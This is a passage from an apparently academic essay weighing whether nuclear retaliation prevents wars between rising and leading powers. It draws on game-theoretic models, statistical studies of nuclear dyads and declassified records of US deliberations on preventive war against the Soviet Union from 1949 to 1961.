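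Their explanation also fits the Soviet Union and China poorly. They say the two avoided nuclear war because of Soviet nuclear preponderance. But in their model, a preponderant state leaves a weaker one alone only if the preponderant state is satisfied, and otherwise imposes its will. They had already argued that the Soviet Union was not a status quo power, so Moscow should have forced China to submit, but it did not.

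### Whether marginal gains matter when both sides may be destroyed

In the previous section's example, the prize was worth 10 and retaliation did 50 in damage. Suppose two equally strong states fight and both suffer that retaliation. The winner ends up with −40 and the loser with −50. Winning is still better than losing by 10, but a state that gave up the entire prize without a fight would end up with zero. With an even chance of victory, war is worth −45 on average, so fighting makes sense only if giving way would be worse than that.

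This problem is hard to see in Kugler and Zagare's game because the game only ranks the outcomes. War is third and giving way is fourth, whether the war would kill ten thousand people or a hundred million. For Brodie and Waltz, the main effect of nuclear weapons is to reverse that order by making war worse than giving way. The game assumes that each side at parity would rather fight than give way, so its conclusion that the bomb has not changed the decision follows from that assumption.

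The assumption that a state would rather fight than yield is reasonable when the state faces conquest, since its leaders might well consider that worse than a nuclear war. It is much less plausible when the dispute is over trade rules or influence in a distant region. Even if both sides would rather yield than fight, each may press the other in the hope that it will back down, as in the competition in risk-taking that Schelling described.

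Kugler and Zagare replied in effect that leaders do behave as if small advantages matter. They pointed out that every American president since Kennedy had worried about a "missile gap" or a "window of vulnerability", and that Gorbachev strongly opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield. But Intriligator and Brito would expect the same worries, since a large enough technical advantage could push a pair of states out of the cone. Leaders may worry about a rival's new weapon because they hope to win or because they fear losing the ability to retaliate, and these examples do not show which.

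*Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey 2023) reviews four recent books that dispute the idea that mutual deterrence reduces competition and makes war less likely. The books give political and strategic reasons why states pursue expansive nuclear policies. Theorists who expected secure retaliation to end arms competition have trouble explaining these policies. But the policies are compatible with the narrower claim that retaliation prevents hegemonic war, since two states can race to build arms without fighting.

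### Two kinds of parity

Kugler and Zagare use the word "parity" in two ways. Their historical evidence concerns power parity, but in a note they tentatively define the stages of their model in nuclear terms. Preponderance means that the other side can barely retaliate. Superiority means that a state could prevail in a nuclear war but would suffer significant losses, and parity means mutual assured destruction.

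The definitions put the late Cold War in different stages. Measured by output, the Soviet Union was still well behind in 1980, and war was unlikely. But the superpowers had been at parity in nuclear forces since about 1974, which put them in the stage where one reckless leader could bring about war. Anyone using the theory has to use one measure consistently. Otherwise, they can use output to explain why there was no war and the nuclear balance to warn that one may be coming.

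Before 1945, parity mattered because two roughly equal states each had a reasonable chance of winning a war. It is disputed whether leaders respond to parity in the same way under mutual assured destruction, when each state has a reasonable chance of being destroyed. The record of earlier wars is evidence about nuclear parity only if they do.

The two measures may also diverge over time. One economy can overtake another and keep growing, but a country does not lose its secure second strike just because its rival becomes richer. Kugler and Zagare observed that each superpower had countered the other's attempts to gain nuclear superiority. If that continued, a rising power could pass through all five stages economically while the nuclear relationship remained at stage 3. This combination is the important one for the claim that nuclear retaliation prevents wars over rising power, but their model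 does not represent it separately.

### What would count against the theory

Since there has been no superpower war, Kugler and Zagare proposed an indirect test. If nuclear weapons transformed deterrence, nuclear states and their opponents should behave differently from states with only conventional forces. If they behave the same way, the case for a nuclear peace is weaker. This is a fair test, though behaviour in minor disputes may be a poor guide to decisions about a war for leadership of the international system.

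Parity alone is a poor test of power transition theorists' model, because the model allows for either peace or war at that stage. They can always explain a peaceful outcome by saying that the leaders were cautious or that one side was satisfied. To make the theory falsifiable, researchers would have to measure satisfaction and attitudes to risk before knowing how a rivalry ended.

The best evidence against Kugler and Zagare would be a rising power that clearly overtook the leading state, remained dissatisfied and had leaders willing to gamble, yet avoided war with a rival that refused to give way. The case against their theory would be strong if both sides had secure nuclear forces and their leaders said that fear of retaliation had restrained them. A major war between two states with secure second-strike forces would count heavily against Brodie and Waltz. Neither has happened. Kugler and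 Zagare acknowledged that stage 4 had not yet occurred in the nuclear era, so they had only indirect evidence for the most distinctive part of their argument.

### Gilpin's doubts about the nuclear peace

Gilpin was also sceptical, but for different reasons. In 1988 he accepted that nuclear weapons had revolutionized warfare, and he doubted that a war between two nuclear powers could stay limited or that either side's losses would be acceptable. But he did not think this had changed international politics. Governments still distrusted each other and prepared for war. They now gave very high priority to avoiding total war, but they had not given up the interests for which earlier states fought.

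Gilpin thought the nuclear peace depended on deliberate policy, and that the weapons alone did not guarantee it. Each superpower feared that the other would exploit a technological breakthrough. A state might still start a war because it expected to grow weaker, or a declining superpower might become desperate enough to try nuclear blackmail and then lose control of the confrontation.

He also argued that leaders have seldom knowingly begun a hegemonic war, and that they usually start a smaller conflict that grows. Neither side in the Peloponnesian War or the First World War got the war it had expected. If hegemonic wars begin this way, one could happen even if every government would refuse to start one deliberately. A government might accept a small clash involving allies and then be unable to keep it from growing.

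The historical comparison has limits. By Gilpin's account, leaders in both cases fought because they thought their advantage was disappearing, and they misjudged how much they would lose in the war. As Waltz argued, nuclear weapons make those losses harder to misjudge, but knowing the danger does not give leaders full control over a crisis, and Schelling's form of deterrence depends on their lacking that control.

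Gilpin admitted that his theory could not predict when a hegemonic war would occur or who would start it, and that it was not falsifiable by strict scientific standards. Decades of peace therefore cannot refute it, but it also gives little basis for estimating how likely such a war is now.

Deudney (2014), in *Hegemony, nuclear weapons, and liberal hegemony*, used the nuclear revolution to challenge Gilpin's theory of change, which relies on hegemonic war to replace an outdated order. In the same volume, Ikenberry suggested that the old order might simply persist. According to Monteiro, Deudney argued that nuclear weapons make both overextension and hegemonic transitions less likely, so that "hegemony is made much easier and durable". Deudney also expected rising economic powers to feel less need to turn their wealth into military strength. But he thought nuclear proliferation and nuclear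 terrorism could make deterrence failures more likely than during the Cold War.

His answer depends on the claim that nuclear weapons prevent great-power war, so it cannot be independent evidence for that claim. It does, however, predict that a rising power will feel less need to arm in peacetime. China's large build-up of conventional and nuclear forces since 2014 is hard to reconcile with that prediction.

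## Statistical studies of nuclear weapons and war

Kugler and Zagare proposed checking whether nuclear-armed states behave differently from other states, and statisticians have tried this in several ways. Some compare the few great-power rivalries of the past 150 years. Others take every pair of countries in the world and compare the pairs that have nuclear weapons with the pairs that do not.

### Twenty great-power cases

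*The War Ledger* (1980), by Organski and Kugler, presents the best-known count in support of power transition theory. The version of the count that covers 1860 to 1980 has twenty cases, each a pair of leading states over a period of years. Organski and Kugler sorted the cases by whether the two states were roughly equal in power and whether one was overtaking the other.

| | War | No war |
|---|---|---|
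| Parity with overtaking | 5 | 5 |
| All other cases | 0 | 10 |

If the five wars had been distributed randomly among the twenty cases, all five would have landed in the top row only about 1.6% of the time, which suggests more than coincidence. But if a historian moved one war to the bottom row, the probability of a pattern at least that lopsided would rise to about 15%, which most researchers would not count as evidence. The cases are also not independent, because a world war sets several pairs of states fighting at once and can fill more than one entry in the table. Whoever selected the cases had to decide which states counted as contenders and how close to equal they had to be, already knowing which of them had gone to war.

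Even if the table is taken at face value, half of the overtakings passed without a war. It suggests that overtaking may be necessary for a war between leading states, but not that it is enough.

Organski changed his mind about whether challengers attacked before or after overtaking their rivals, and the answer depends partly on how power is measured. Power transition theorists usually use economic output. Many other researchers use an index from the Correlates of War project, a database of wars and national capabilities, which combines population, urban population, energy use, iron and steel production, military personnel and military spending. A country preparing for war increases its military personnel and spending, so it may pass its rival on the index while its economy is still smaller. The order matters because a war that starts before the overtaking could be a preventive war by the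 declining state, while one that starts well afterwards looks more like a war started by a challenger that expects to win.

All five wars in the table took place before 1945, so it has no data on what happens when a nuclear-armed challenger overtakes a nuclear-armed leader. Organski and Kugler studied nuclear confrontations separately and, according to the publisher's summary, concluded that nuclear arsenals "do not make the difference that is usually assumed".

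### Counting every pair of states

To get more observations, researchers began studying pairs of states, or dyads. Each observation is one pair in one year, called a dyad-year or pair-year. With 190 countries there are almost 18,000 pairs, so a few decades produce hundreds of thousands of pair-years. The outcome studied is either war, usually defined as at least 1,000 battle deaths, or a "militarised dispute", a much broader category that includes threats and shows of force as well as fighting.

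Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war fall steeply when both states have nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars become more likely when only one does. This appeared to support Waltz, at least for pairs in which both states are nuclear-armed.

Bell and Miller's reanalysis, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), found that pairs of nuclear-armed states are not significantly less likely to fight wars, and are neither more nor less prone to low-level conflict. Earlier work had implied that such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Bell and Miller also found that pairs with one nuclear-armed state have no more wars but do have more low-level conflict, apparently because states expand their interests after they acquire nuclear weapons.

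*Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009), a study of international crises from 1945 to 2000, reported that the opponents of nuclear-armed states show restraint in turning to violence, but that nuclear weapons have little effect on how often crises occur.

### How zero wars became a factor of 2.7 million

Rauchhaus's findings differ so widely from Bell and Miller's because the data contain almost nothing on the main question. In Rauchhaus's dataset, pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons account for 805 pair-years and no wars, while all other pairs account for about 454,800 pair-years and 62 wars (Beiser-McGrath 2020, *Separation and Rare Events*).

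Those other pairs had about one war for every 7,300 pair-years. At that rate, the nuclear pairs would average about 0.11 wars over their 805 pair-years. The chance of seeing no wars among them would therefore be about 90% if nuclear weapons had no effect, compared with 100% if nuclear weapons made war impossible. Because these chances are so close, the absence of war among the nuclear pairs is very weak evidence that nuclear weapons prevent it.

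Logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, estimates the effect that makes the observed record most probable. When a category contains no wars, that effect is infinite. Assuming that the risk of war is cut to a tenth fits the record slightly better than assuming no change, a thousandth fits slightly better still, and the fit keeps improving as the assumed risk falls. The software has to stop somewhere, so the number it reports has no real meaning. Figures like 2.7 million can arise this way, and Bell and Miller attributed that one to a computational error.

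Statisticians call this problem separation. The usual remedy, Firth's method, amounts in the simplest case to adding half an observation to each of the four cells of the table (war and no war, nuclear and other). This is a sensible way to avoid infinite estimates in a small dataset. Here it turns zero wars in 805 pair-years into half a war in 806, which is about four and a half times the rate among the other pairs. (Beiser-McGrath, working from rounded figures, says six times.) The corrected result implies that nuclear weapons cause war, although the method was meant only to reduce an implausibly strong protective effect.

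Beiser-McGrath found the same reversal in data on economic sanctions. Across about 370,000 pair-years from 1951 to 1999, no pair of states had both new sanctions and a war in the same year, yet Firth's method produced a statistically significant finding that sanctions make war more likely. Rainey had already warned in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (2017) that the remedy often builds in too much prior information and makes estimates look more precise than they are. Bell and Miller used a method of this kind, so their finding of no significant reduction may be partly due to that method.

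Beiser-McGrath recommends a different starting assumption, centred on no effect, which at least keeps the estimate in the same direction as the data. But in the sanctions example, the data added so little that the result looked much like the starting assumption.

A single war could also change the result greatly. The 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan killed more than 1,000 people. If the dataset had counted one such war among the 805 pair-years, the nuclear pairs would have had nine times the war rate of the other pairs.

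How surprising it is to see zero wars depends on how often these states would have fought without nuclear weapons. At a rate of one war per 100 pair-years, about eight wars would be expected, and chance would be a very poor explanation for seeing none. If the rate were one per 1,000, there would be a 45% chance of seeing none. The rate can't be estimated from this dataset, because it doesn't include the same rivals in the same years without nuclear weapons.

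### Finding a fair comparison

The average pair of countries is a poor guide to how often nuclear rivals would have fought without nuclear weapons. In *No paradox here?*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) point out that the usual dataset gives Botswana and Costa Rica the same weight as India and Pakistan. They scored conflict from 1954 to 2010 on a scale that reached 7 in the worst cases. The 44 nuclear pairs averaged 0.25, compared with 0.01 for pairs with no nuclear weapons. This gap does not measure the effect of nuclear weapons, because states with dangerous enemies are more likely to build them, and most other pairs have neither a reason to fight nor the means to reach each other. Conflict also varied widely among the nuclear pairs. India and Pakistan averaged 3.54, while 25 of the 44 pairs, including Britain and France, had no conflict at all.

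When a colony becomes independent, a dataset of country pairs gains a hundred or more new ones, nearly all of them peaceful. *The Hazard of War*, a reanalysis of work on democracy and peace, argues that the probability of war in a pair therefore cannot stay constant as the number of countries grows. It adds that one year of peace or war is not independent of the next, and that the pair-year framework cannot adequately correct for this.

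Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, re-examined Bell and Miller's evidence with these differences between pairs of states in mind. Their finding that nuclear-armed states start more disputes depended on including every pair and treating all pairs as comparable, and it was not robust to other ways of handling the differences. Suh did find a robust deterrent effect, in that other states are less likely to target a nuclear-armed state in a militarised dispute.

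This is some support for the view that merely possessing nuclear weapons helps a country. But Suh's result covers nuclear-armed targets of all kinds, and most of their potential challengers have no nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith's data include about 46 pair-years with one nuclear-armed state for every pair-year with two. Because disputes include threats, the result is also mainly about everyday coercion. It does not show that two nuclear-armed great powers avoid war with each other.

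Bailo and Goldsmith tried to make a fairer comparison using synthetic control. For each pair of countries they studied, they combined other pairs into a weighted mixture whose history resembled that pair's before it went nuclear, then compared the pair with the mixture afterwards. They had enough data to do this for India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. They were testing the stability-instability paradox, the idea that nuclear weapons prevent nuclear war but encourage conventional fighting. Only one of the three pairs behaved as the idea predicts. The method improves on comparing India with Costa Rica, but three pairs are too few to settle much, and none involves a rising power about to overtake the leading state.

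### Does a survivable force matter more than a bomb?

Two versions of the nuclear peace claim depend on whether weapons can survive and be used. A yes-or-no variable for whether a state has nuclear weapons does not measure this, and a few studies have tried to measure it more directly.

Kroenig and Trager (2015) began *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* with a model of the stability-instability paradox. Two states decide whether to start a conventional war, and if either does, both decide whether to launch a nuclear attack. If one side could destroy most of the other's weapons by striking first, both know that a conventional war would tempt it to do so, and that the weaker side might launch early to avoid losing its weapons. A small war would therefore become nuclear, so neither side starts one. When both sides have a secure second strike, this danger is smaller and conventional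 war becomes a more usable option.

They tested the idea on 624 pair-years between 1950 and 1992 in which both states had nuclear weapons. They called a pair stable if each state could deliver a weapon to the other's homeland, and unstable if one could not.

| | Pair-years | Militarised disputes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can retaliate | 306 | 32 | 10% |
| At least one cannot | 318 | 14 | 4% |

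After controlling for trade, distance, democracy and the conventional balance, Kroenig and Trager estimated that moving from instability to stability raised the probability of a dispute by 952%. For a pair with average characteristics, this is a rise from about 0.05% to 0.5% a year, and the confidence intervals around the two estimates overlap heavily. The nine nuclear-armed states in the data can form at most 36 pairs, so the 624 pair-years provide far less evidence than 624 independent observations would. Kroenig and Trager report that the effect remained when they dropped the main nuclear rivals, although their table still lists all 624 pair-years for that check.

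Their main measure also does not really capture survivability, because it records whether a missile or bomber had the range to reach the other capital, or whether the state had submarine-launched missiles. By this standard the American-Soviet relationship became stable in 1956, when American planners might still have hoped to destroy most Soviet bombers on the ground. A stricter version also treats a pair as unstable if one side owns at least 75% of the warheads. The effect is then smaller but still statistically significant.

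If the result is right, it counts against the view that secure retaliation brings peace at every level of conflict. It is still compatible with the narrower claim about hegemonic war, because two states may threaten each other more freely when they trust that neither will start a nuclear war.

Kroenig and Trager's model does not show, however, that exposing a rival's arsenal would reduce conflict. In the model, a nuclear strike can come only after someone has started a conventional war, and neither side expects the balance of power to change. These assumptions exclude a surprise attack by a dominant power that fears losing its position, which is the case that matters most in Fearon's and Powell's models. Kroenig and Trager acknowledge that in some other models a nuclear advantage makes its owner more aggressive and conflict more likely.

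The other attempt to separate survivability from numbers concerns who gets their way in a crisis. Kroenig (2013) studied 26 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises between 1946 and 2001 and found that the state with more warheads tended to win. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, re-examined the data and found that an error in the original file had grouped the 26 pairs into 17 clusters, which made the result look more certain than it was. When they corrected the error and used a method suited to small samples, the probability of seeing a pattern this strong by chance rose from 0.3% to about 7%, above the customary 5% limit.

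Higgins and colleagues also questioned several historical judgements. The data included France in the 1961 Berlin crisis, when it had tested a bomb but had no arsenal. The 1969 border clashes between China and the Soviet Union were coded as a Soviet victory, although Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island. To allow for doubt about such cases, they ran the analysis many times, choosing at random between the original coding and their own. When they gave their corrections as a whole even a 5% chance of being right, the effect of superiority was no longer significant at the looser 10% level.

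An assured second strike was a better predictor of victory, significant at the 5% level in all but two of their specifications and close to it in those two. They suggest that leaders who fear any nuclear attack on their cities care little about the difference between a hundred warheads and a thousand, a view Brodie and Jervis would have shared. But Higgins and colleagues urged extreme caution because the sample is so small. The state with more warheads was also almost always stronger conventionally, so the data offer hardly any cases for separating the two effects. The results also concern winning crises, which is different from avoiding war.

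*Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that numerical nuclear superiority still has a modest role, mainly in helping a state that is weak in conventional forces but far ahead in nuclear ones resist coercion. It also argues that successful conventional coercion of a nuclear-armed state should be rare, because the attacker has to win while holding back enough to avoid escalation.

### Could the long peace be chance?

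Other research examines whether wars in general have become rarer since 1945, rather than studying pairs of states. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analyzed the 95 interstate wars that the Correlates of War project records between 1823 and 2003. These wars range from 1,000 battle deaths to more than 16 million in the Second World War. Clauset classified the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large.

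| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Large wars were thus about half as common after 1940 as before. To test whether that could be luck, Clauset kept the wars' start dates but gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical record, and repeated this many times. Although the underlying danger never changes in these simulated histories, about 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940, because long quiet periods are normal when a few huge wars dominate the record.

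Clauset then extended the simulations into the future. If large wars kept occurring once every 12.8 years, the postwar pattern would take about another century to become distinguishable from chance by the usual standard. If there were no large wars after 2003, it would take only a few decades less.

One objection is that the 62% figure counts a peaceful stretch anywhere in a simulated history. A test of nuclear deterrence would use a period chosen in advance, the years after 1945, and a specific period is less likely to be peaceful by chance. By a rough calculation from Clauset's totals, the average rate for the whole record would produce between eight and nine large wars in 64 years, and five or fewer about 15% of the time. That is well below 62%, but it is still not strong evidence of a change.

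The larger problem is that Clauset's test covers all large interstate wars, including Korea and Vietnam. Nuclear deterrence could have prevented wars between the leading states without affecting other wars, and a count of all large wars might not show this. Clauset accepts that the process that produces wars may have changed after 1945 but argues that any worldwide change cannot have been dramatic. On the model's assumption that nothing has changed, the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War is about 43% per century.

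The results for wartime deaths are similar. Ice, Scouras and Toton (2022), in *Wartime Fatalities in the Nuclear Era*, could not reproduce earlier figures and considered them misleading. In their own analysis, deaths since 1945 as a share of world population are consistent with those of many other periods.

A test that needs more than 150 years to detect a halving in the rate of large wars will miss many real changes, so these findings do not show that the peace was luck.

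### Two rivalries among thousands of pairs

In Bailo and Goldsmith's data, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) account for 57 of more than 560,000 pair-years, and the United States and China for 47. An estimate of nuclear weapons' average effect therefore mostly reflects other relationships, such as that between Britain and Israel, and there is little reason to expect it to hold for two states competing to lead the international system.

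More data of the same kind would not solve this. If nuclear retaliation prevents wars over rising power, an approaching power transition should cause fewer wars when both states have a secure second strike than when they do not. Estimating that difference requires several cases in which a dissatisfied challenger overtook a nuclear-armed leader, and Kugler and Zagare could not point to one. Without such cases, a regression must assume how the effects of parity and nuclear weapons combine, and that assumption determines the result.

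The datasets also do not record motives. They code war as zero whether American officials in the early 1950s held back for fear of Soviet bombs or never seriously wanted to attack.

The historian Francis Gavin criticized statistical studies of nuclear politics and urged researchers to read historical documents. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose own study had found that nuclear superiority does not make coercive threats more successful, replied on the website Good Authority that Gavin underrated quantitative analysis. They have a good case on how often nuclear threats work, since a historian who studies only the famous crises may choose unusual ones. But Gavin's advice is better for explaining why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China while it still had the chance, because the reasons, if anyone wrote them down, are in the minutes and memoranda of the time.

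## Archival evidence on the Soviet rise

If assured retaliation kept the peace between Washington and Moscow, the danger of an American attack should have been greatest before Moscow could retaliate. Officials who decided against attacking in those years should also have had reasons other than fear of retaliation. Declassified minutes, war plans and damage estimates offer a rough check on when the Soviet Union could have retaliated, who in Washington wanted to attack first, and why they lost the argument.

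### When Moscow could have retaliated

*Hope Springs Eternal* (Milne 2017) uses Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris's warhead inventory to trace how American and Soviet officials judged their own vulnerability. The table gives the inventory's totals in round numbers, along with approximate figures for the forces that could carry the weapons between continents.

| Year | American warheads | American long-range forces | Soviet warheads | Soviet long-range forces |
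|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 250 bombers | 5 | A few bombers, one-way flights only |
| 1955 | 2,400 | 1,300 bombers | 200 | Bombers, mostly on one-way flights |
| 1962 | 25,500 | 1,500 bombers, 350 missiles | 3,300 | 150 bombers, a few dozen intercontinental missiles |
| 1970 | 26,000 | 500 bombers, 1,700 missiles | 11,700 | 150 bombers, 1,600 missiles |

The warhead totals include thousands of battlefield weapons that could not reach the other side's homeland, so launcher counts are a better measure of each side's ability to retaliate.

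The Soviet Union became capable of some retaliation against American cities in the early 1950s. By 1953, on Milne's figures, it had about 120 nuclear weapons but only about 50 bombers that could reach the continental United States, and their crews could not have flown home. In October of that year, the US National Security Council judged that such flights could do serious damage, especially by surprise. An American first strike would have greatly reduced the Soviet force, but historians disagree about how much would have survived. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union in the 1950s, while others point out that American bombs were few and had small yields early in the decade.

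By the end of 1960, American analysts thought that some retaliation was likely even after an American first strike. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, the analysts who wrote a Pentagon study that December had little confidence that counterforce alone could prevent unacceptable damage to the United States, whoever struck first. In 1963, Kennedy's advisers told him that unacceptable damage was certain. This was about a decade before the 1974 date in Intriligator and Brito's account of mutual deterrence.

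The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years. For roughly another decade, a first strike might have worked. For a short period around 1961, a first strike might have worked, but Soviet retaliation would probably have destroyed several cities.

### The monopoly and NSC 68

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The military historian Gentile found that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945 and influenced planning, although its supporters were often cryptic about it because attacking first violated a strong American ideal.

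The United States also had only about 50 bombs in 1948. That year's war plan called for dropping them on 20 urban and industrial areas, and planners expected this to halve the Soviet capacity to make war. Truman rejected the plan and asked for a more careful estimate of what bombing would achieve. In May 1949 a committee of officers from across the armed services, chaired by General Hubert Harmon, reported on an enlarged plan to hit 70 cities with 133 bombs. As Milne recounts, the committee expected the attack to kill between 2.7 and 6.7 million people and cripple 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into parts of Western Europe.

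Even before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, its army could threaten to overrun Western Europe if the United States attacked. A preventive war in the late 1940s would thus have begun with atomic bombing and continued as a long conventional war for Europe, and the United States had demobilized most of the army it would have needed to fight it.

The Soviet test of August 1949 made the argument over preventive war public. A year later, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly proposed starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned the speech. The Air Force suspended the commandant of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. Truman responded on the radio that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators".

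The fullest official treatment is in *NSC 68*, the policy review that Paul Nitze's planning staff at the State Department finished in April 1950. Its drafters forecast that by mid-1954 the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs, and that 100 of them, if they reached their targets, would seriously damage the United States. (The Soviet stockpile in 1954 was in fact about 150, with far fewer bombers able to deliver it than the forecast assumed.) Nitze's staff considered a deliberate war before that date and gave three kinds of reasons against it:

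- **Military:** The United States could attack only with atomic weapons, and these would not make the Kremlin give in. Soviet forces could still overrun most of Eurasia, and Western Europe might never recover.
- **Moral and domestic:** Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and doubt that the war was just.
- **Political:** Even a victory would not settle the ideological conflict, and the victors would still have to build a tolerable order among people who resented them.

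Fear for American cities was not among the main reasons. Intelligence officers that year estimated that a Soviet attack could kill about 10 million Americans, while Air Force officers estimated 3 to 6 million. Milne found that officials considered such losses terrible but recoverable. Nitze's staff did favor preemption, meaning that the United States would strike first if it had clear warning of a Soviet attack.

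The historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989) that officials took the closing of this window seriously. Their view of American strength did not follow the warhead ratio, though. In 1950 and 1951 they feared that a general war would come too soon, because rearmament had barely begun and much of the army was in Korea. Their confidence grew from 1952 as the new bombs and bombers arrived, and some of them became readier to escalate in Korea. On this reading, the best moment for a preventive war was around 1953 or 1954, four or five years after the monopoly ended. This makes the timing test harder for the view that only military weakness held Washington back, because that weakness had largely gone by then.

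### Eisenhower considers the alternative

When Eisenhower took office, the United States had nearly 1,200 nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device in August 1953. On 8 September, Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the United States could deter Moscow by staying able to inflict more harm than Moscow could hope to inflict. But if that contest went on indefinitely, he thought, the expense would lead to war or to some form of dictatorship at home. Americans might then have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

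Eisenhower was thinking aloud and did not order anyone to plan such a war, but the memorandum is about the closest match in the American record to the reasoning in Fearon's model. In it, a president who accepted the current balance of power considered war because of how he expected that balance to change.

Military officers made more specific suggestions in 1954. A study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the option of deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a real menace. A team at the Air War College devised Project Control, a plan to use American air power to force the Soviet Union to disarm and give up Eastern Europe, and to bomb it if it refused. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that a deliberate war would violate America's founding principles.

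Eisenhower's own objections were more practical. In June he asked senior officers what they would do with a victory. He said they would have a ruined area from the Elbe to Vladivostok, with no government or communications and millions of people starving. In August he told a reporter that preventive war was impossible because it would leave "several cities lying in ruins". By then he was counting Soviet retaliation as a reason against such a war, even though few Soviet bombers could have got through and none could have returned.

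The disagreement was sharpest at a meeting of the National Security Council (1954) on 24 November. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the Chiefs could guarantee success in a war with the Soviet Union only until it achieved "atomic plenty". After that, he said, Moscow might no longer be afraid to start one. Radford expected a showdown by 1959 or 1960 if the United States kept merely reacting to Communist moves. He wanted it to take greater risks but declined to name specific actions because these would be partly diplomatic and economic.

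Dulles said the coming nuclear balance was the one respect in which the American position in the world was generally deteriorating. He argued that action in Indochina or even China would not change this, and that only action against Russia could stop the growth of Soviet nuclear power. He asked how the United States could do this without going to war, and Radford had no answer. Eisenhower, who was losing patience, said he could see no real difference of policy among the people in the room.

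The next month the council's planners drafted a new basic policy paper, which the National Security Council (1954) took up on 21 December. They wrote that only an agreement or large-scale military action could stop the growth of Soviet nuclear capabilities, and that starting such action was unacceptable to the United States and its major allies. The draft ruled out preventive war and any "acts intended to provoke war". Another passage, still in brackets because the departments had not settled it, gave two reasons for avoiding even provocative acts: such acts could deprive the government of the public support it would need in a war, and they might lead Soviet leaders to attack first by convincing them that the United States was about to attack. The council adopted the rejection of preventive war in January 1955, and a later council report repeated it for both the Soviet Union and China.

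Allied opinion mattered militarily because American bombers depended on foreign bases, and the planners believed that the Soviet Union could already devastate the countries that provided them. At the November meeting, Radford complained that Britain and France had in effect vetoed American action in Indochina that spring. A preventive war would have given them a far stronger reason to object.

The December draft projected that American productive capacity in 1959 would be more than twice that of the Soviet Union, even though the Soviet economy was growing faster. The Soviet nuclear arsenal alarmed the participants in the November meeting, but none of them proposed a war to prevent the Soviet economy from catching up. Their alarm about the arsenal matches the last row of the worked example earlier, in which the dominant power is most tempted to attack while its rival is close to having a secure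 force. In the Soviet case, then, nuclear weapons created much of the motive for preventive war that they later removed.

### Berlin, 1961

In 1961 Khrushchev was threatening to end Western access to West Berlin, and NATO could not hold the city with conventional forces. On 20 July Kennedy heard the annual briefing of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small, secret body that estimated the results of a nuclear war for both sides. The American Prospect (1994) published notes of the meeting and interpreted them as evidence of a plan for a surprise American attack in late 1963, when the American lead in missiles would be largest. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) convincingly rejects that reading. The briefing covered the usual scenario of a Soviet surprise attack and an American response, in which 48 to 71 million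 Americans would die. The military drew up its war plans outside the subcommittee.

U.S. officials did study a first strike that year, however. In September, new satellite photographs led intelligence officers to cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, and Henry Rowen of the Pentagon worked out how a small force of bombers, flying low to avoid radar, might destroy those launchers and the Soviet bomber bases. The existing war plan called for more than 3,200 weapons against targets across the Communist world. Kaysen and Rowen's attack would have hit fewer than a hundred aim points and avoided cities, and they thought it might kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens.

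They gave it a fair chance of success. According to Fred Kaplan's history *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), they expected 2 or 3 million Americans to die if it went well and 10 to 15 million if it went badly. Kaplan reports that Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, told Kaysen he was crazy. Nitze, by then a Pentagon official and generally a hawk, also opposed it. He doubted that the attack would eliminate every Soviet weapon, and a few remaining ones could destroy New York and Chicago. The Soviet Union also had hundreds of shorter-range missiles that it could fire at Western Europe.

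The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961) is the text of Kennedy's 13 September briefing on the existing war plan. It contains the same warning that some Soviet long-range weapons would probably reach the United States even if it struck first with everything it had.

Kennedy didn't dismiss the idea at once. Later that month he asked the commander of the bomber force how long it would take to plan a surprise attack on Soviet long-range forces alone. But in October he approved a sequence of steps for Berlin that began with diplomatic and economic pressure and moved to conventional fighting before any use of nuclear weapons.

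This episode is the best evidence in the Soviet case for the some-chance version of the claim, because Soviet retaliation was uncertain. If possessing nuclear weapons had been enough to deter an attack, officials would have had little reason to study one. If only assured retaliation deterred leaders, the weak Soviet force of 1961 should have made an attack tempting, especially with Berlin at stake. Instead, the possibility that a handful of Soviet weapons would survive was enough to dissuade Nitze. The 10 to 15 million deaths in the bad case were not much worse than what intelligence officers had thought bearable in 1950. But the 1950 figure was for a war that Moscow might force on the United States, whereas in 1961 an American president would have had to choose to accept those deaths.

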